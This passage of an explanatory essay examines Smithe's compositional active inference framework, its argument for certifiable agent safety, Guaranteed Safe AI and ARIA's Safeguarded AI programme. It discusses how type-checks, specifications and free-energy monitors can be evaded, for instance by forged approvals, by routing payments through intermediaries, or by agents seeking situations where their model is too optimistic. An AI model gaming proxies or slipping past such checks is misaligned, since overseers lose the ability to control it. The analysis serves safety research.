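Here q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are beliefs about the two components, and o<sub>2</sub> is the actual observation. The first component's observation, o<sub>1</sub>, is what q<sub>2</sub> implies about the variable that joins the two components. A similar sum holds for components placed side by side.

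Tull and colleagues conclude that an agent can minimise free energy globally by minimising it within each component. However, the belief about the whole is the product of q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, so it can't represent correlations between the components. Also, q<sub>2</sub> affects both terms, so adjusting it to suit only the second component can fail to minimise the total, as in the warning light example.

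Choosing actions involves a different quantity. Tull and colleagues derive the standard formula for planning, in which the probability of a candidate policy a is

plan(a) ∝ habit(a) · exp(−F(a) − G(a))

The first factor is the agent's prior tendency to choose the policy, and F(a) measures how well the policy fits the current observation. G(a), the expected free energy, is the sum of the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the hidden state were known and a "risk", the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Suppose a wobbling cyclist expects to stay upright with probability 0.95 by braking and 0.7 by pedalling, and staying upright has probability 0.99 in the cyclist's preferred distribution. If everything else is equal and hidden states fully determine observations, G is 0.04 for braking and 0.78 for pedalling, so the cyclist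 brakes with probability 0.68. The derivation relies on approximations, and Tull and colleagues say that more could be done to establish their accuracy.

Their composition theorems cover F but not G, and a small example shows why G needs separate treatment. Suppose two agents share one bicycle, and the preferred outcome is that exactly one of them takes it. The joint preferences give probability 0.49 to each agent taking it alone, 0.01 to both reaching for it and 0.01 to neither doing so. Considered alone, each agent prefers taking the bicycle and leaving it equally. If each independently takes it with probability one half, each has a risk of zero. But half the time both reach for it or neither does, and the risk for the pair is 1.27. A manager with the joint preference could coordinate them, but the group's plan would then come from the manager, not from its members' separate plans.

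In a February 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, a research organisation for categorical cybernetics, Jules Hedges describes work in progress with Smithe and distinguishes passive from active inference. In passive inference the prediction channels are fixed, and only their approximate inversions are learned. Hedges says it is easy to prove that learning converges to the correct inversion of the whole if one trains the stage nearest the observation until it settles, then trains the stage before it. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that it also converges when the stages train in parallel.

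Hedges uses "active" inference here to mean learning the predictions and the inversions together. Hedges and Smithe think that the result then no longer holds, because the second stage's inversion depends nonlinearly on predictions that the first stage is still learning. Hedges states the conjecture as "compositional active inference can fail to converge to true beliefs", even in an environment that doesn't change. The post gives no proof or counterexample. Hedges hopes that the interactions between components might also produce something useful, such as creativity, but adds that nothing is yet known about how these interactions behave.

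The conjecture is compatible with the theorem of Tull and colleagues, which is about adding up free energies for given models and beliefs, not about whether learning converges. The conjecture isn't directly about control, which Hedges discusses separately as a matter of treating predictions as commands, so that predicting "my arm will rise" makes the arm rise. An agent that learned to ride a bicycle by riding it would have to learn and control at once, and neither the theorem nor the post establishes that it could do so one component at a time.

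## The argument that such agents would be safer

Smithe's case for safety rests on what people can check about an agent before it acts, rather than on how well it learns. The argument appears in the two-page abstract of *Structured Active Inference* and a few paragraphs of the appendices. An agent's interface lists the actions open to it in each situation, so a computer can check that a plan contains only permitted actions. Goals and constraints can be written as predicates, formal statements that a system either satisfies or doesn't. People can then judge whether a group of systems satisfies a predicate by examining its members and how they connect. If all this holds, operators could withhold a goal from an agent until they had certified, "within bounds", that pursuing it was safe.

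For that last step Smithe cites the original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it fails. Smithe's framework offers a language for world models and the outline of one for specifications. Type-checking would do a small part of the verification.

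### What interfaces and types rule out

The claim about interfaces is most secure for software. Smithe's example is a calculator language, which has two operations that take two numbers each (addition and multiplication), one that takes a single number (negation), and a constant for every real number:

p = {+, ×}y² + {−}y + ℝ

An expression that gives three numbers to the multiplication sign doesn't fit p, so an agent whose interface comes from p can't send it. Smithe suggests deriving agents' interfaces in this way from APIs, the rules by which programs call one another. The program at the other end enforces the same rules, so the interface in the model can match the real one exactly. Physical agents lack this advantage because, for example, a robot's arm can knock over a glass even if the modeller never listed that as an action.

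Permitted actions can also do harm. Suppose a software agent can pay a company's approved invoices, but can only reject unapproved ones or request approval for them. A type-checker will catch any plan to pay an unapproved invoice, but it will accept a plan to pay a fraudulent invoice that somebody approved by mistake, because the action is permitted and the harm lies in its result. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

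A designer can respond by adding conditions to the types, such as allowing payment only when two people have approved the invoice. This works if the designer can name the danger and the software can detect it. But ten independent yes-or-no safeguards produce 1,024 situations to model, and a forged approval defeats the approval requirement by making the agent observe the wrong situation. Smithe presents typed policies only as a step towards safety, and the invoice example supports that claim.

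### Goals as formal predicates

Safety usually depends on what happens over time. The company might require that the probability of paying a fraudulent invoice within the next 1,000 steps be at most 0.1 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an existing logic for such requirements, probabilistic computation tree logic, in which this one reads

P<sub>≤0.001</sub> [ F<sup>≤1000</sup> fraudulent payment ]

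Here F<sup>≤1000</sup> means "at some point in the next 1,000 steps".

Smithe proposes to obtain logics for agents from category theory, using a structure called a fibration. Each model has its own predicates, and whenever one model maps to another, a rule translates predicates on the second into predicates on the first. Rich enough fibrations also support the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

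The appendices identify just one such collection, in which the predicates on a model are the possible prior distributions over its hidden states. For the invoice agent, one such predicate would be the prior belief that 95 per cent of invoices are genuine. This is a starting assumption and can't express a limit on what the agent does later. Smithe says that more expressive collections are possible, perhaps with a "fuzzy, quantitative, temporal logic", but leaves the details to the "interested or intrepid reader" of a textbook by Bart Jacobs. That reader would also have to adapt the textbook's theory to systems. So the part of the framework needed to state safety constraints doesn't exist yet.

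Even with a working logic, the designer would still need a way to control the agent. Under Tull and colleagues' planning formula, an agent can still choose a policy with a very high expected free energy, though it is unlikely to. Suppose that paying a suspicious invoice at once has an expected free energy of 3.0 and seeking a second approval has 0.1, with everything else equal. The agent will pay at once about 5 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the designer has to remove the forbidden policy before the agent chooses, or give it a prior probability of zero. Smithe writes of goals being "gated" but does not specify a mechanism.

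The right predicate is also hard to state. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often can't deal with semantic properties, because they typically have no analytical form. Whether advice is harmful, for example, depends on many facts about the recipient's life. A measurable proxy is easier to write down, but an agent that plans well may satisfy the proxy and defeat its purpose. If a rule forbids payments to companies on a fraud list, the invoice agent can obey the rule and still send them money through an intermediary.

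But many useful specifications don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. They also suggest conservative rules, which forbid some safe behaviour to exclude all unsafe behaviour. A specification for a whole system can also be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian in an image. Smithe's proposal is most plausible for agents with narrow jobs and constraints of this kind.

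### From the parts to the group

Smithe expects that we will be able to judge whether a group satisfies a constraint from its members and their pattern of interaction. In the appendix, Smithe compares this to David Spivak's result that the steady states of a composite dynamical system can be calculated from those of its components and their wiring. Smithe offers no such theorem for safety constraints.

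Suppose the company runs two invoice agents and allows each to spend £10,000 a day, but can afford only £15,000 in total. Both agents can keep to their limits and still spend £20,000 between them. Limits of £7,500 each would guarantee the total, but they would also block harmless spending on a day when one agent needs £10,000 and the other £2,000. A manager agent could move the budget between them, but then the proof would have to cover the manager too. Compositional proofs are possible here, but someone has to find local constraints that protect the group without stopping it from doing its work.

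The second difficulty arises because, as Smithe states in the appendix, not every system on a joint interface splits into systems on the separate interfaces. For example, if a shared coin toss decides which of two agents pays an invoice, each pays half the time and exactly one pays. No two independently updating agents behave like this. As with side-by-side inference, looking at the agents separately loses the correlation between them, so someone who knows only that each pays half the time can conclude only that the probability of a double payment is between 0 and 50 per cent.

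Modelling the coin as a third component, connected to both agents, restores the split. This helps designers who built the group and know about the coin, but it is less useful when agents adapt to one another after deployment and form a group that nobody designed. In February 2025, *As One and Many* reported no earlier work that had reconstructed the generative model of such an emergent group or compared it with its members' behaviour.

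Dalrymple and colleagues also treat compositional verification as unfinished, because many AI components have no formal specification. They point to methods that infer a division into parts, along with contracts between the parts. The explicit interfaces of Smithe's agents would help with this, although a list of permitted inputs specifies much less than a contract about behaviour. The general approach has wide support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes building systems from smaller verified components among its approaches to guaranteed safety.

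Smithe hopes that a logic of systems will also help to distribute shared goals among agents. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya, Smithe and three others, 2024) examines what it means to share a goal. "Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen, and the paper treats a shared goal as an anticipation that several agents have in common. Each agent's model predicts the actions of the whole group.

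Those models don't make the agents' beliefs compatible, so Albarracin and colleagues add a sheaf, a structure that combines local pieces of data into a whole if they agree wherever they overlap. For example, if one invoice agent models suppliers A and B and another models B and C, their models combine only if they agree about B. If the models don't combine, the agents disagree, and existing mathematical methods might reduce the disagreement. Albarracin and colleagues leave a demonstration to future work and say that their proposal "does not provide a specific testable model yet". Even if the models combine, the agents may be unsafe, because both could trust the same forged documents from supplier B.

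### Whether the model matches the world

A proof that an agent will behave safely is a proof about a model, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that formal guarantees "are only as good as the model". *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) likewise says that formal methods can check what follows from a physical theory's assumptions, but only experiments can show whether the theory fits the world.

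Zac Hatfield-Dodds applies this objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' framework in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework hasn't solved the safety problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, counts the talk as one of the two most substantive critiques.

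Smithe's phrase "within bounds" points to the best reply, which is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

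(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is 37 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. To establish that rate by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need to see about 300,000 independent steps without an error, in the same conditions as deployment. Planning makes this harder, because an agent looks for actions that seem good according to its model and may therefore seek out situations in which the model is too optimistic. The bound quantifies the modelling objection, but the error rate has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

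Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that where a model can't predict what people will do, it can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier can require safety under all of them. They argue too that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because humans might be unable to audit such a model, and they acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to cover human behaviour. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

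They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, and handing control to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model. Active inference suits this well because free energy is always high when something very unexpected happens, so an operator could use it as an alarm. A convincing forgery would not set off the alarm, because it would look exactly like what the agent expects.

Smithe's design makes errors in the world model a bigger problem for certification. Dalrymple and colleagues keep the world model separate from the AI system's policy so that people can audit it, whereas Smithe's agent plans with its own generative model. If the certifier also relies on that model, a single error misleads both of them, so the certifier needs an independent model. An agent's certificate may also stop being valid as the agent learns and revises its model, and the agents Smithe sketches that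 change their own structure would need frequent recertification.

### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification has also taken too much work for most systems. In HACMS, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But as Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size.

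AI is changing this, because it has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI coding agents could make it feasible to verify many infrastructure components for the first time.

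This answers much of the cost objection for any property that someone has already stated formally, but it does not answer the modelling objection. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can help with those too, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. But a proof that the invoice agent never pays without approval does not show that the approvals are genuine. Smithe's framework also faces an earlier obstacle, because AI cannot prove that an agent satisfies a predicate until there is a logic in which to write that predicate.

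### The VERSES white paper

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* has 20 authors, with Smithe listed twelfth, so one can't read it as a statement of Smithe's personal views. In it, Friston and colleagues propose a network in which people and AI systems share beliefs and form a collective intelligence. Every agent would have an explicit generative model, and agents would communicate by sending probabilistic beliefs, each labelled with its subject and origin. This would require a common modelling language and communication protocol. The white paper sets out four stages of development. The first, with a timeframe of six months, is agents that act to reduce their uncertainty, and the last, with a timeframe of eight years, is a planetary "super intelligence".

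Friston and colleagues base their safety argument on transparency and mutual understanding. They call current AI systems largely "black boxes" and say that people could query explicit models directly, examine their inferences afterwards and measure their biases. They discuss alignment in terms of "sympathetic" intelligence, meaning the ability to share parts of a model with others and take their perspective. They warn that a network could settle into a bad equilibrium, such as one that eliminates diversity of opinion or resembles predators and prey. They also write that unfair bias and abuses of power "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means", and that regulation and new social norms will probably be necessary.

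The section on ethics contains no formal specifications, proofs or tests. Its argument also has a gap, because an agent that understands someone's perspective can use that understanding to deceive them. Smithe wrote *Structured Active Inference* alone 18 months later. It keeps the white paper's preference for explicit models and adds the idea of certification.

### Smithe and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

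Smithe's documented connections with the programme are intellectual and personal. *Structured Active Inference* cites the programme's thesis, borrows its word "safeguarded", and builds on a draft textbook by David Jaz Myers, who now leads one of its projects. But Smithe thanks VERSES, not ARIA, for financial support. The theory team page on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site describes 22 projects and doesn't name Smithe as a leader or team member. A June 2026 list of project leads on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page doesn't include Smithe either. These lists cover only the theory projects, so they don't rule out an informal role or one elsewhere in the programme.

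Several of Smithe's colleagues hold grants. Myers's team, which includes Sophie Libkind and David Spivak, is developing a mathematical framework for modelling the environments in which AI systems operate. David Corfield leads a project on philosophy and applied category theory, and Dylan Braithwaite is on a team designing a programming language for categorical ideas. Matteo Capucci's project is the closest to what Smithe's argument lacks. It aims to build a logical framework for reasoning about complex systems, including how their behaviour over time relates to how their parts fit together.

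The programme has changed since Smithe cited it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. In late 2025, ARIA dropped that part and moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA later narrowed its planned applications to focus on cybersecurity.

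ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Ammann directs it, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. It funds an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce verified software and models. It has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims that include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The theory projects continue, and Ammann still describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet. ARIA has kept the mathematics closest to Smithe's work but has given up on building the kind of gatekeeper that would put Smithe's certified goals into practice.
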